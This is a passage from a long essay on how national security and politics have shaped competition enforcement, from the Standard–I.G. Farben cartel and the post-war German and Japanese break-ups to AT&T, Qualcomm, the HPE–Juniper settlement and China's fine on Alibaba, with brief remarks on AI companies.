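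Without the agreement, Arnold's case would have been much weaker. If Standard had invented butyl by itself, sold it to Germany and refused to show it to the United States Navy, the military damage could have been just as great. But section 1 of the Sherman Act requires an agreement that restrains trade, and a company may normally choose its own customers. O'Keefe repeats a 1942 newspaper report that Standard did refuse to reveal its process to the Navy. The Act prohibited the division of markets, though the refusal probably angered the public more.

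An earlier case followed the same pattern. In 1940 the government sued Bausch & Lomb, an American lens maker, for agreeing with Carl Zeiss of Germany that neither would sell in the other's territory without consent. Officials feared that the cartel was holding back production of military instruments. The company accepted a decree that ended the agreement but expressly let it keep its patents on military optics, including those it had obtained on Zeiss's behalf.

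How much the cartel contributed to the rubber shortage is less clear. Berge, who ran the Antitrust Division after Arnold, wrote in *Cartels* (1946) that I.G. had obtained the best American techniques without revealing any significant detail of its own. In the indictment reproduced by the Mazal Library, American prosecutors at Nuremberg alleged that the agreements had delayed buna production in the United States until 1940. Standard's vice president replied, in Time's *Criminals All*, that there had been no cartel, and that the patents his company bought had given the country buna, high-octane aviation fuel and an ingredient of TNT.

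Patents were probably not the main obstacle to making synthetic rubber by the time of the decree. Time reported in early 1942 that all the American owners, including Standard, had pooled their synthetic rubber patents on 19 December after prodding from the Justice Department. The government wanted 400,000 tons of rubber a year and had signed contracts for less than half of that. Natural rubber had been cheap before the war, so few companies had much reason to build synthetic rubber plants, with or without a cartel. The decree gave everyone access to the patents and cut Standard's ties to I.G., but the country still had to build the factories.

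The government also used a wartime law, the Trading with the Enemy Act. About two hours before the court entered the decree, the Alien Property Custodian, who took over enemy-owned property, seized I.G.'s interests in the patents and the joint companies. In 1944 he claimed Standard-I.G.'s interests too. Wyzanski ruled that the Custodian had no authority to take patents that I.G. had validly assigned to the American company before the war. So even this law did not let the government keep an American company's property just because the company had dealt with the enemy.

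### Breaking up I.G. Farben

In 1944, before Germany surrendered, the US Antitrust Division proposed splitting up companies such as I.G. Farben, opening German laboratories to foreign inspection, and perhaps removing some companies from Germany altogether. The Potsdam Agreement of August 1945 committed the Allies to decentralising the German economy to eliminate "the present excessive concentration of economic power".

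I.G. Farben supplied the German war effort with synthetic rubber, fuel and much else, and built a plant at Auschwitz to exploit the prisoners' labour. An American investigation after the war concluded that Germany could not have started the war in 1939 without the company. In November 1945 the Allied Control Council, through which the four occupying powers jointly governed Germany, passed a law seizing the company's plants. The Council cited the company's part in building up Germany's capacity for war and the need to stop Germany threatening its neighbours again. The law provided for destroying the plants that served only for war and dispersing ownership of the rest.

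The Soviet authorities took I.G. Farben's plants in their zone. In the west, American officials at first ran the plants as several dozen separate units, but the Allies eventually regrouped most of the business into three companies, Bayer, BASF and Hoechst, which began trading independently in the early 1950s. Each was big enough to compete abroad, so the break-up ended I.G. Farben's near-monopoly of German chemicals without reducing the industry to small firms.

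The Decartelization Branch, which had 94 lawyers and investigators at its peak, ran the American programme for other companies. In its mission statement, the branch described concentrated German industry as a menace to world peace and to the rebuilding of Germany as a democracy. The branch identified another 70 companies and cartels as candidates for break-up or dissolution. A military government law of February 1947 prohibited excessive concentrations of economic power and directed officials to treat companies with more than 10,000 employees as suspect. *De-Nazifying by De-Cartelizing* (Crane, 2023) concludes that I.G. Farben was nonetheless the programme's only major success. The Allies reorganised German coal and steel separately.

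When the head of the branch proposed breaking up companies that made ball bearings and locomotives, General Lucius Clay, the American military governor, told him to apply a "rule of reason". Clay meant that Germany's recovery and the cost to American taxpayers should come first, whereas antitrust lawyers use the phrase for an inquiry into whether an agreement harms competition. Nineteen members of the branch signed a letter of protest. An earlier head of the branch, James Martin, had already resigned and told the *New York Times* that American corporations were protecting their German business partners, which Clay denied.

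By 1949 the programme was effectively over. Crane describes two explanations. An internal history written for the American High Commissioner emphasised the conflict between the antitrust lawyers and the businessmen and generals who ran the rest of the occupation. John Stedman, the secretary of a committee that investigated the programme, thought confusion about its purpose mattered more. Some officials wanted to punish the Germans or destroy their ability to make war, while others wanted German industry as a defence against the Soviet Union. Stedman thought the only proper aim was to make Germany democratic, but that was a long-term project and Clay was making short-term decisions. The British and French were also unenthusiastic, and few Germans knew much about competition law.

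The programme was vulnerable because it depended on a military judgement that could change quickly. A large German steel or engineering company that looked like a future threat in 1945 looked like an asset against Stalin three years later, even if its market share had not changed.

### Dissolving the zaibatsu

By the end of the war, the four largest zaibatsu, Mitsui, Mitsubishi, Sumitomo and Yasuda, controlled about a quarter of the paid-up capital of Japanese companies. In each, a family holding company owned shares in a bank, a trading company, mines, factories and shipping lines. A zaibatsu could be powerful across the economy without having a monopoly in any one industry.

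The United States announced in September 1945 that it favoured dissolving these combines. Corwin Edwards, an American economist who led a mission to Japan early the next year, gave the fullest account of the reasons. He argued that the zaibatsu had kept wages low and prevented an independent middle class from developing, and his argument did not depend on whether the families had wanted war. In his account, low wages meant that Japanese people could buy little of what the factories made, which encouraged the search for markets and territory abroad. Without an independent middle class, no group at home was strong enough to restrain the army.

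The evidence that the zaibatsu had wanted war was mixed. They profited from arms contracts and conquest, but many army officers distrusted the old zaibatsu families and preferred newer groups such as Nissan, which moved its headquarters to occupied Manchuria. In 1932 ultranationalists assassinated Dan Takuma, who ran Mitsui.

General Douglas MacArthur, who commanded the occupation, worked mostly through the Japanese government. A liquidation commission took shares from 83 designated holding companies and from members of ten zaibatsu families, and sold them to employees and the public. In 1947 MacArthur's headquarters went further and ordered the complete dissolution of the Mitsui and Mitsubishi trading companies, each of which split into well over a hundred small firms. Japan also passed a permanent Antimonopoly Law in April of that year, modelled partly on American statutes.

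A separate deconcentration law followed in December 1947. It covered companies that restricted competition, or made it hard for others to do business independently, because of their size in one line of business or their combined position in many. Including combined positions was important because an American court would normally have looked at each market separately and might have found no monopoly in any of them.

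In February 1948 the commission designated 325 companies under this law. The policy already had powerful opponents in Washington. Senator William Knowland attacked it as socialistic, and George Kennan, the State Department's chief planner, thought it would leave Japan too weak to resist communism. Kenneth Royall, the Secretary of the Army, had said in January that the original plan to disarm Japan now conflicted with the need to make it self-supporting. A board of American businessmen arrived in Tokyo in May and reviewed the list. The commission eventually ordered changes at 18 of the companies, splitting 11 of them, including Japan Steel and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries.

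The zaibatsu families permanently lost control of their companies, but many of the companies regrouped after the occupation by buying one another's shares and borrowing from the same bank. The three parts of Mitsubishi Heavy Industries merged again in 1964. Japan did not return to military rule, but it had also adopted a new constitution, given up its armed forces and carried out a sweeping land reform, so it is hard to say how much the break-ups contributed.

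### Did concentrated industry help the Nazis?

Both programmes assumed that concentrated industry had helped produce dictatorship and war. Berge wrote that Germany's cartels had given Nazism "decisive support". Senator Harley Kilgore, who led wartime hearings on the subject, said the cartels had made the Nazi seizure of power possible. Tim Wu revived the argument in *The Curse of Bigness*.

Most historians outside the Marxist tradition reject the claim that big business paid for Hitler's rise. Stapp (2019), in *Tim Wu's Bad History*, collects much of their evidence. Before 1933 the Nazi party got most of its money from membership dues and admission charges. Its programme called for nationalising trusts, and most leading industrialists backed Paul von Hindenburg against Hitler in the presidential election of 1932. The historian Henry Turner found that small businessmen, squeezed between the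 cartels and the unions, supported Hitler more than the heads of large companies did. The steel magnate Fritz Thyssen was unusual in giving money early.

Industrialists changed their position once Hitler was chancellor. On 20 February 1933, he and Hermann Göring met more than twenty of them, and the banker Hjalmar Schacht asked for three million marks for the coming election. I.G. Farben paid 400,000 marks a week later. The historian Thomas Childers, whom both sides quote, thinks the money helped Hitler consolidate his rule but calls the payments closer to political extortion than enthusiastic support.

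In *Fascism and Monopoly*, Daniel Crane (2020) accepts this chronology and makes the narrower claim that concentrated industry helped Hitler become a dictator once he was in office, though it did not put him there. Hitler did not control every part of the state in early 1933, and he needed organisations that could carry out his policies quickly. I.G. Farben had about 120,000 employees and owned newspapers. Its managers privately doubted the regime, but by May they were lining up workers to hear Nazi speeches. Crane also argues that a large company had more to trade than a small one, because it could offer money and administration across a whole industry. In return, the regime could protect its monopoly profits. The regime would have found it harder to make the same bargain with hundreds of competing firms.

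Germany had about 2,100 cartels by 1930, up from four in 1865, and they already set prices and output in most major industries. In July 1933 the government gave itself power to force companies into cartels, and in 1936 it made cartels part of the state administration. Crane takes this as evidence that the existing cartels made political control easier. But these events also show the regime capturing industry, and a government that could create compulsory cartels by decree might have managed without the old ones, though more slowly. Many of the cartels consisted of small and medium-sized firms, so the danger came more from collusion than from size.

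The economist Tyler Cowen, whom Stapp quotes, objects more broadly that war, civil conflict, scapegoating and falling prices seem to explain dictatorship better than industrial concentration does. He suggests adding Russia, China and Cambodia to the comparison. Crane could still be right, since he claims only that concentration contributed to dictatorship in Germany. But one country's experience cannot show how much it contributed, or whether Hitler would have failed without it.

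Crane finds that most of the conduct that concentrated German industry would be unlawful under today's antitrust rules, so Germany does not support the neo-Brandeisian case for major changes to those rules. German courts enforced cartel agreements from the late nineteenth century, and nothing in German law stopped the chemical companies from merging in 1925. An American court applying the consumer welfare standard would very probably have objected to both the cartels and the merger. But the rules Crane has in mind apply to cartels and mergers, so a company that gained similar power over a government through its own research would not have broken them.

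### Powers that came with the occupation

The Allies could break up companies for military reasons because they had defeated the countries where those companies were based. They assumed supreme authority over Germany in June 1945, and Japan's surrender placed its government under MacArthur's orders. Under the laws they made or required, the Allies could act on the basis of a company's war potential or size, without first showing that I.G. Farben or Mitsui had broken a competition law. American competition enforcers have no such authority over American companies in peacetime.

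The break-up of I.G. Farben did not depend on a finding of guilt. The Control Council seized the company almost three years before the judges at Nuremberg ruled on its managers. The judges acquitted all 23 managers of waging aggressive war and of conspiring to do so, as Lindner recounts, and convicted 13 of plunder or of crimes involving slave labour. On the company's agreements with Standard and other foreign companies, the judges wrote that they could find no counterpart to the Sherman Act in international law, according to the text of the judgment in the Mazal Library. The prosecution had not shown that any of these contracts was a crime in itself.

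The occupations influenced later peacetime law. *Monopoly Menace*, a history of western Europe's cartels, attributes the continent's turn against them after 1945 to depression, fascism and war. But the laws that followed, including West Germany's 1957 statute, mainly prohibited restraints on competition. They did not give officials a general power to break up companies that might help a future war effort. Japan's Antimonopoly Law of 1947 had gone a little further, allowing the authorities to break up a company that had an undue advantage over its competitors, even if it had done nothing wrong. That test was also economic, and Japan repealed it in 1953, the year after the occupation ended.

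## AT&T and Qualcomm, where national defence was argued against enforcement

In occupied Germany and Japan, the United States treated a company's military importance as a reason to break it up. Within the United States, military importance has more often protected companies, because officials who depend on their products have asked competition enforcers to leave them alone. Such a request helped the telephone company AT&T in the 1950s, but a similar one did not prevent its breakup in the 1980s.

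### AT&T keeps its factories

The Justice Department sued AT&T under the Sherman Act in January 1949. AT&T's Bell System ran most of the country's telephones, and its subsidiary Western Electric made nearly all the equipment the system used. The government argued that this arrangement shut out other manufacturers and that regulators could not tell whether Western Electric was overcharging the Bell companies, which passed their costs on to telephone users. It wanted the court to separate Western Electric from AT&T and split Western Electric into three companies.

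Four months later, President Harry Truman asked AT&T to run Sandia, the laboratory in New Mexico that engineered nuclear weapons. Western Electric, which was also the main contractor for the Nike anti-aircraft missile, took over management of the laboratory in November. The government was therefore trying to split up AT&T while giving it some of the country's most sensitive military work.

During the Korean War, the Defense Department asked the Justice Department to postpone its case against AT&T. In July 1953, Defense Secretary Charles Wilson wrote to Attorney General Herbert Brownell that the suit threatened the Bell System's defence work. A few years later, a House investigation led by Emanuel Celler, the co-sponsor of the 1950 merger law, found that AT&T had supplied much of the letter's text. The investigators also obtained a memorandum by AT&T's general counsel about a talk with Brownell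 at a West Virginia resort. According to the memorandum, Brownell suggested that the company look for practices it could give up without real injury to its business.

The case ended in a consent decree in January 1956. AT&T kept Western Electric but had to stay out of unregulated businesses, except for government work. It also had to license its existing patents, including those on the transistor, mostly free of charge. The economist Martin Watzinger and colleagues later found that these licences led to more innovation by other companies, but not in telecommunications, where AT&T could still keep rivals out.

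Wilson's letter had influence because the Justice Department could decide how hard to press its case and what to accept in a settlement. The letter did not show that AT&T had obeyed the law, and no judge ever ruled on it.

### The break-up that the Pentagon opposed

The Justice Department sued AT&T again in November 1974, alleging that the company was using its control of local telephone networks to hold back competitors in long-distance calls and equipment. A competitor's long-distance call had to travel over AT&T's local lines at each end, so AT&T could make the connection expensive or inconvenient.

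The trial began in early 1981, as Ronald Reagan took office. His Defense Secretary, Caspar Weinberger, told a Senate committee that AT&T's was the most important network serving the country's strategic systems. He had urged the Attorney General to drop the suit, saying it was essential to "keep together this one communications network" (quoted in O'Keefe).

William Baxter, the head of the Antitrust Division, refused. He was sympathetic to the Chicago School and argued for a break-up on economic grounds. He thought a company with a regulated local monopoly would always have the means and motive to disadvantage competitors in neighbouring markets, so the two kinds of business needed separate owners. According to O'Keefe, Reagan sided with Baxter. AT&T agreed to a settlement in January 1982 and two years later gave up its local telephone companies, which became seven regional ones. It kept its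 long-distance business, Western Electric and its research arm, Bell Labs.

The decree met part of Weinberger's concern by requiring the local companies to maintain a single point of contact for national security and emergencies. A break-up can therefore go ahead despite a military objection, with conditions added in response.

Critics of the break-up now talk more about Bell Labs, which had relied on income from the telephone monopoly, than about the network. The laboratory shrank afterwards, particularly once AT&T spun it off in 1996, and the United States lost its lead in telecommunications equipment. That harm was real, but it took more than a decade to appear and had other causes, and Weinberger had not predicted it. But long-distance calls also became cheaper, and customers got a wider choice of equipment.

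### O'Keefe's survey

To find out how often security affects enforcement, O'Keefe, then a policy researcher at OpenAI, collected past American cases in 2020. He announces twelve but lists and codes eleven, and a few of these are whole periods of enforcement. He coded each case on five points:

- whether the security concern was about the same conduct as the competition concern ("direct") or about something else ("indirect")
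- whether the government sued or threatened to sue ("active") or held back ("passive")
- whether the president took part
- whether security and economics called for different outcomes
- which of them prevailed if they did

He illustrates the first distinction with a company that sells guns and butter. If the company wants to merge with another gun maker, and the government makes lower gun prices a condition of approval, the government is using competition law directly. If the company wants to merge with another butter maker, and the government uses that merger to bargain for cheaper guns, the use is indirect.

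Security and economics conflicted in seven of the eleven cases. They did not conflict in the other four, which include the wartime rubber case.

| Case, with O'Keefe's date | What happened | What prevailed |
|---|---|---|
| Union Pacific, 1943 | Officials stopped a price-fixing prosecution of railroads in wartime | Security |
| Oil cartel, 1952 | Truman reduced a criminal case to a civil one, and his successors settled or dropped it | Security, mostly |
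| United Fruit, 1953 | The government delayed a suit, brought it, then settled on modest terms | Security, mostly |
| Uranium cartel, 1972 | Gulf Oil paid $40,000, and the foreign members faced no charges | Security, probably |
| AT&T, 1974 | The break-up went ahead | Economics |
| Transatlantic air fares, 1984 | Reagan ended an investigation after British protests | Security |
| Defence mergers, 2015 | The Pentagon withdrew its request for a power to review mergers itself | Economics |

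In the oil case, there were military reasons both for and against prosecution. The big oil companies had been charging the US Navy more than they charged France or Uruguay, but Truman's security advisers warned that prosecuting them would help Soviet propaganda. Then Iran nationalised its oil industry, and the government needed the same companies to keep Europe supplied. The companies agreed to join a consortium in Iran only if they got immunity from antitrust law for producing oil there. The Eisenhower administration granted it and dropped the parts of the case about production and refining.

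O'Keefe found only one case in which the US government actively used antitrust law for an unrelated security aim. The United Fruit Company had nearly 65 per cent of the American banana market and large plantations in Guatemala, whose left-wing government was seizing its land. By 1953 the Justice Department had enough evidence to sue. Company officials told the State Department that a suit would damage them throughout Latin America, and the administration postponed it. After a coup backed by the United States removed the Guatemalan government in 1954, American diplomats wanted to show that they did not work for United Fruit, and the suit went ahead. Foreign policy determined when the government sued, but O'Keefe points out that the investigation had begun for economic reasons, and the Justice Department brought an ordinary monopoly case.

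O'Keefe also sees a trend from security towards economics. Security prevailed in all four conflicts that he dates between 1940 and 1972, and economics in two of the three after that. He suggests that the rise of the Chicago School and the end of the Cold War may explain the change, and that the trend could reverse if security became more urgent again.

He warns that so few cases leave much uncertainty, that he is not a historian, and that records of security officials' influence may be hard to find. The trend is weaker than even these caveats suggest. He dates the uranium case to 1972, when the cartel formed, but the Justice Department learned of it only in 1978. Using the 1978 date would split the later cases evenly, two each. He also leaves out the first AT&T suit, in which security prevailed. And because he looked for cases where writers had already discussed security at length, his survey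 cannot show how often officials raised security and enforcers ignored it.

His finding that the government rarely uses antitrust law to pursue unrelated security aims is more convincing, and adding the first AT&T suit would not change it.

Judges have been less receptive than enforcers to national defence arguments. In 1978 the Supreme Court held in *National Society of Professional Engineers* that a restraint's lawfulness depends on its effect on competition, and that other public benefits cannot excuse it. The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory body, reported in 1994 that no court had allowed an otherwise illegal defence merger on security grounds. The board thought most security claims were really about efficiency, such as a better weapon at a lower price, which merger law already considers. It advised the Pentagon to raise any other security claims with the enforcement agencies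 before they decided whether to sue.

### The order against Qualcomm

In *FTC v. Qualcomm*, the security argument did reach a court, but at the stage of deciding whether a remedy should take effect. Qualcomm is an American company that makes modem chips, which connect phones to mobile networks, and owns many of the patents that every such phone has to use. The FTC sued in January 2017 over three practices. Qualcomm sold chips only to phone makers that had bought a licence to its patents, refused to license those patents to rival chip makers, and paid Apple large incentives to use its chips.

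The FTC's main theory is that Qualcomm's royalties put rival chipmakers at a disadvantage. Suppose a fair royalty is $8 a phone, but a phone maker that needs Qualcomm's chips for some of its models agrees to pay $13 on every phone, including those with a rival's chip. The extra $5 raises the cost of using either company's chip, but Qualcomm receives the $5 and can cut its chip price to make up for it, which the rival cannot do.

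Judge Lucy Koh ruled for the FTC in May 2019 after a trial without a jury. She ordered Qualcomm to stop making chip sales depend on a licence, to renegotiate its existing licences, and to license its patents to rival chip makers on fair terms.

Qualcomm appealed and asked the court to suspend the order until the appeal was decided. In an unusual move, the Justice Department supported Qualcomm against the FTC. It argued that the order would reduce Qualcomm's spending on research and weaken the United States in 5G, the new generation of mobile networks. Ellen Lord, a senior Defense Department official, added that harming Qualcomm could undermine efforts to reduce China's dominance in 5G. An Energy Department official gave a similar warning.

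The FTC replied that antitrust law does not allow a court to consider such arguments. It also disputed them, since the law assumes that an industry innovates more when nobody restrains competition. The officials made their statements after the trial, so the FTC had no chance to cross-examine them.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, suspended the main parts of the order in August 2019. When deciding whether to suspend an order, a court considers the appeal's chances, the harm to each side and the public interest. The judges found serious questions about Koh's legal reasoning. On the public interest, they noted the departments' view that the order "threatens national security" and the Justice Department's claim that it would harm consumers.

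A different panel reversed Koh's judgment entirely in August 2020, without relying on national security. It held that Qualcomm had no antitrust duty to license its competitors, and that contract or patent law could deal with any broken promise to license on fair terms. The panel rejected the theory about royalties because phone makers paid the same amount whichever chip they used. It said any overcharge harmed Qualcomm's customers, and that this harm was outside the market for chips. It also found that the payments to Apple had not shut out enough competition to violate antitrust law and had already ended.

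The panel found no violation, so it had no remedy to weigh against national defence. The security argument helped Qualcomm keep its business model during the appeal, but the company won on ordinary antitrust grounds. The case therefore does not show whether an appeals court would weaken a justified order because the Pentagon objected to it.

### HPE, Juniper and the intelligence agencies

The Justice Department sued in January 2025 to stop Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) from buying Juniper Networks for $14 billion. The two companies were the second and third largest American suppliers of wireless networks for big organisations, behind Cisco. Juniper's share of the North American market had grown from 1.7 per cent in 2019 to 10.7 per cent in 2024. HPE had a programme called "Beat Mist", named after Juniper's main product.

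Enforcers measure concentration with an index that adds up the squares of all the companies' market shares. When companies with shares *a* and *b* merge, the index rises by 2*ab*. HPE had about 16 per cent of the market and the company it was merging with had about 10.7 per cent, so the merger would add roughly 2 × 16 × 10.7, or 342 points. The government's expert calculated a rise of 343, to 3,874. The federal guidelines presume harm when a merger adds more than 100 points and leaves the index above 1,800. But the merged company would have about 27 per cent of the market, less than the 30 per cent at which the Supreme Court has presumed a merger unlawful.

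The department settled in June, less than two weeks before the trial. HPE agreed to sell Instant On, a business with about 0.1 per cent of the relevant market, and to license some of Juniper's AI software to a competitor. A month later, as Axios' *Scoop* (2025) first reported, officials said that the intelligence agencies had pressed the department to allow the merger because it would help American business compete with Huawei, the Chinese equipment maker. A source told Fortune (2025) that officials saw the combined company as a "bulwark" against Huawei in markets that Huawei might otherwise dominate. MLex's *HPE-Juniper resolution based on merits, considered national security concerns, US DOJ says* (2025) reports that a department spokesperson publicly confirmed part of this, saying that the intelligence community had taken its concerns directly to the department's leaders.

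Judge Casey Pitts's *Order Granting Motion for Entry of Final Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, recounts what the states that opposed the settlement later uncovered. On 21 May 2025, HPE's chief legal officer and a lobbyist took the national security argument to the CIA's deputy director and a senior Defense Department official. Gail Slater, the head of the Antitrust Division, told HPE in June that she did not think merging companies into "national champions" would advance national security. Her deputies considered Instant On plainly inadequate. HPE then appealed to more senior officials, who settled. The Justice Department fired two of the deputies in July, citing insubordination.

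It is hard to say how much the security argument contributed. Officials emphasised it to Axios two days after the firings, when the department needed an explanation. One of the fired deputies, Roger Alford, blamed political connections. Another possible reason, according to Pitts, was that the government might have lost at trial because the companies' market shares were fairly low.

Pitts reviewed the settlement under the Tunney Act of 1974. Congress passed the Act after the conglomerate ITT obtained a lenient settlement and was accused of offering to help pay for the Republican convention. The Act requires a judge to decide whether a settlement is in the public interest, but Pitts read this as mainly a question about competition. He found that HPE should have disclosed its contacts with the security officials, and that the government should have disclosed other remedies it had considered,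 including HPE's offer not to raise prices for a year. He nonetheless approved the settlement on 12 August 2026. He had little doubt that the merger might reduce competition, but if he refused, the department could drop its case and the merger would go ahead without conditions.

The California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement in Response to Court Approval* describes the court's approval as given under duress, after the administration had threatened to dismiss the case. Judge Pitts wrote only that there was a reasonable chance of dismissal. In the Daily Journal's *HPE-Juniper ruling raises questions about future of Tunney Act* (2026), legal experts asked whether the Act still had any practical force. The states may still bring their own suit against the merger.

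No court has examined whether the merger helps against Huawei. That argument might not have helped HPE at trial, because the alleged harm was to American buyers and the benefit would come mostly in other countries. The Supreme Court held in 1963 that a merger's benefits in one market cannot excuse harm in another. HPE settled, so it did not have to prove the benefit or overcome that rule.

### National assets or too few suppliers

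Defenders of large American technology companies argue, much as Weinberger did, that the country needs them intact. James Fitzpatrick, a former Trump administration official, wrote in The Washington Times (2025) that security should be central to antitrust decisions because American companies need scale to compete with Huawei. The argument is stronger for AI than for office networks, because data centres and chips cost so much that only a few companies can afford to build the most advanced systems. A break-up might leave none of the resulting companies able to keep up with Chinese rivals.

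Fitzpatrick's figures are less persuasive. He says Huawei has about 30 per cent of the global telecommunications market, while the leading American company has 6 per cent of the enterprise networking market. These are different markets, so the comparison does not show how far behind American companies are. By his account, Juniper had 2 per cent of the enterprise market and HPE had no notable share, so merging them would add little scale.

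The opposing argument is that a country with few suppliers is vulnerable. If its armed forces rely on one company, that company can raise prices or refuse the military's terms, and a flaw in its product affects every unit that uses it. The American Economic Liberties Project, an antimonopoly group, told the Justice Department that the HPE merger would leave fewer companies supplying technology. The Pentagon had a similar worry in 2015, after Lockheed Martin bought the helicopter maker Sikorsky, and drafted a law to let it review defence mergers itself. It dropped the proposal when the Justice Department and the FTC replied that their existing guidelines were flexible enough.

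Competition law can address part of this second argument, because the Pentagon may pay more when two of its suppliers merge. O'Keefe concludes that a security claim counts in court only if an enforcer can restate it as harm to a buyer, and that calling it a security claim then adds nothing. Enforcers may still prioritize cases that affect both security and competition. But refusing to supply the Pentagon would not by itself break antitrust law, just as Standard Oil's reported refusal to help the Navy did not.

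The arguments for and against enforcement both get stronger as a company's large lead in AI grows. The armed forces become more dependent on the company, and they also have more to lose from an order that disrupts its work. Officials are likely to notice the disruption first, because a break-up would interrupt projects already under way, while the danger of relying on one supplier may not become obvious until something goes wrong. The company also has a strong incentive to remind them of the disruption, as AT&T, United Fruit and HPE did. Military power that might make a company dangerous could therefore also make the government less willing to sue it.

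The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Antitrust and National Security*, a research project on remedies for AI labs, starts from the position that antitrust law is not an appropriate way to pursue national security. It considers what a court should do after an AI lab has lost a case, since a break-up or an order to share data could disrupt systems or oversight that national security depends on. For example, a court that ordered a company to license an advanced hacking model to its competitors, as AT&T had to license its patents, would restore some competition but also give more companies a weapon. The project does not propose changing what an enforcer has to prove or exempting companies that matter to defence, and it has not yet settled when security should decide the choice of remedy. A judge making that choice would need evidence from someone other than the defendant and the agencies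 that buy from it.

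## Alibaba and Omnicom, where competition enforcement touched politics

Security officials wanted competition enforcers to hold back in the AT&T and HPE cases, but political leaders may also want enforcers to act. China's competition regulator fined the online retailer Alibaba in 2021, during a Communist Party campaign against the power of private capital. Since 2025 the FTC has pursued advertising agencies that it accuses of cutting off money to media with unpopular political views. Both enforcers relied on ordinary competition offences and did not charge any company with having too much political power, so what they had to prove may differ from their reasons for acting.

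### Ant Group's cancelled share sale

By 2020 Alibaba, which Jack Ma co-founded in 1999, ran China's leading online marketplaces, Taobao and Tmall. Its affiliate Ant Group ran Alipay, a payment app with about a billion users, and arranged loans for consumers and small businesses. Ant kept only about two per cent of these loans on its own books, so banks would bear most of the losses if borrowers failed to repay.

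Ant planned to sell shares in Shanghai and Hong Kong in November 2020 and expected to raise at least $34 billion, more than any company before it. On 24 October, Ma told a conference in Shanghai that Chinese banks had a pawnshop mentality and that regulators were holding back innovation. On 2 November, financial regulators summoned him and published draft rules requiring online lenders to fund at least 30 per cent of any loan made jointly with a bank. The Shanghai exchange suspended the sale the next day, two days before trading was due to start, because Ant might no longer meet the conditions for listing.

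Competition law played no part in this decision. The regulators were concerned about Ant's lending and had started tightening the rules before Ma spoke, but they had approved the share sale only two weeks before it was stopped. The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed Chinese officials, reported that President Xi Jinping had personally decided to stop the sale. The government never confirmed this.

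### What the regulator had to prove against Alibaba

On 11 December 2020 the Politburo, a body of senior Communist Party leaders, called for stronger action against monopolies and the "disorderly expansion of capital". Thirteen days later the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR), China's competition authority, announced that it was investigating Alibaba.

SAMR charged Alibaba under a provision of the 2008 Anti-Monopoly Law that prohibits a dominant company from making its trading partners deal only with it, unless it has a valid reason. Merchants called the practice "choose one of two". According to SAMR's decision of 10 April 2021, Alibaba had pressed important merchants since 2015 not to open shops on competing marketplaces or join their sales promotions. It monitored the merchants with data and algorithms, and could drop those who disobeyed from its own promotions or rank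 them lower in its search results.

The law presumed a company dominant if it had at least half of a market. SAMR defined the market as online retail platform services in China, where Alibaba took about 71 per cent of the revenue of the ten main platforms in 2019. It found that the practice had shut out competing platforms, harmed merchants and reduced consumers' choice. An American enforcer could bring a similar case under section 2 of the Sherman Act, because a monopolist that ties up the merchants its rivals need may be excluding those rivals.

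The statute allowed a fine of between 1 and 10 per cent of the previous year's sales. SAMR chose 4 per cent of Alibaba's 2019 sales within China:

455.712 billion yuan × 0.04 = 18.228 billion yuan

That was about $2.8 billion, the largest antitrust fine in China's history. SAMR could have set it anywhere from about 4.6 billion to 45.6 billion yuan. It cited the nature, seriousness and duration of the offence but did not explain how they led to 4 per cent. In 2015 Qualcomm had paid 8 per cent of its Chinese sales, though its fine was only a third as large. SAMR had so much discretion that political considerations could have raised or lowered the amount without appearing in the decision.

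SAMR ordered Alibaba to stop the practice and report on its compliance for three years, but did not break up the company. Alibaba could have challenged the decision in court but chose not to. Its shares rose by more than six per cent on the next trading day in Hong Kong, apparently because investors had feared something worse.

### Why China acted when it did

SAMR did not have to prove "disorderly expansion of capital", which was a political slogan. Its case against Alibaba was also probably sound. The rival retailer JD.com had complained to the authorities about the same practice in 2015 and sued in 2017, years before Ma's speech. A Beijing court ruled for JD.com in December 2023 and awarded it one billion yuan.

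The timing is harder to explain by competition alone. Merchants had complained publicly about the practice for five years, and Chinese enforcers had largely left the big internet companies alone. American and European governments were also turning against large platforms in late 2020, which may have encouraged SAMR. But many observers think the party wanted to show Ma and other entrepreneurs who was in charge. Alibaba owned the South China Morning Post and a large stake in Weibo, a social network. In March 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had asked the company to give up media assets because they worried about its influence on public opinion. If these accounts are right, Alibaba's political power was a reason to act against it, though the charges did not mention it.

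The campaign soon spread to other companies, and in October 2021 SAMR fined Meituan, a food-delivery company, 3.44 billion yuan for a similar exclusivity practice. In 2022 China amended the Anti-Monopoly Law to state that antimonopoly work must follow the Communist Party's leadership. Ma gave up control of Ant in January 2023. By then the government wanted private companies to help revive the economy, and in February 2025 Xi invited Ma to a meeting with leading entrepreneurs.

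Within six months, the party weakened a company with enormous reach in finance, shopping and media. It used financial rules to stop the share sale, competition law to impose the fine, and informal pressure for much of the rest. This may encourage people who fear that an AI company could escape public control, but the Chinese public had no more say over these decisions than over Alibaba's. The party could also relax the pressure as easily as it had applied it.

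### The Omnicom order

An American enforcer has less freedom because a company can make it prove its case before an independent judge. Many companies settle instead, particularly when they want approval for a merger. In December 2024 the advertising group Omnicom agreed to buy a competitor, Interpublic, for $13.5 billion. They were the third- and fourth-largest media buyers, which negotiate with broadcasters, websites and other publishers for space on behalf of advertisers. The merger would create the largest media buyer and leave five major groups instead of six.

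The FTC's *Analysis of Agreement Containing Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) sets out a theory of collusion. An agency that refuses on its own to advertise on a popular but controversial website puts itself at a disadvantage, because its clients lose an audience that other agencies' clients can still reach. If all the agencies refuse together, none has that disadvantage. The website loses revenue and may have to produce less, its readers lose some of what they valued, and advertising space elsewhere may become more expensive. With one fewer competitor, the remaining agencies would find it easier to agree on a boycott and to detect and punish any agency that broke it.

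FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson's main evidence that this had already happened was a congressional investigation of the Global Alliance for Responsible Media. The World Federation of Advertisers, whose members accounted for roughly 90 per cent of the world's advertising spending, set up the group in 2019 and closed it in 2024. Omnicom and Interpublic were among the group's founding members. Investigators for the House Judiciary Committee concluded that the group had organised its members to cut off revenue to outlets and commentators it disapproved of. Ferguson called this history troubling but took no position on whether the group had broken antitrust law.

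The FTC did not need a new liability test to bring the case. Section 7 of the Clayton Act did not require it to prove past collusion, though past collusion is normal evidence against a merger. The FTC's theory also counts lost quality and choice as harm, which the consumer welfare standard allows.

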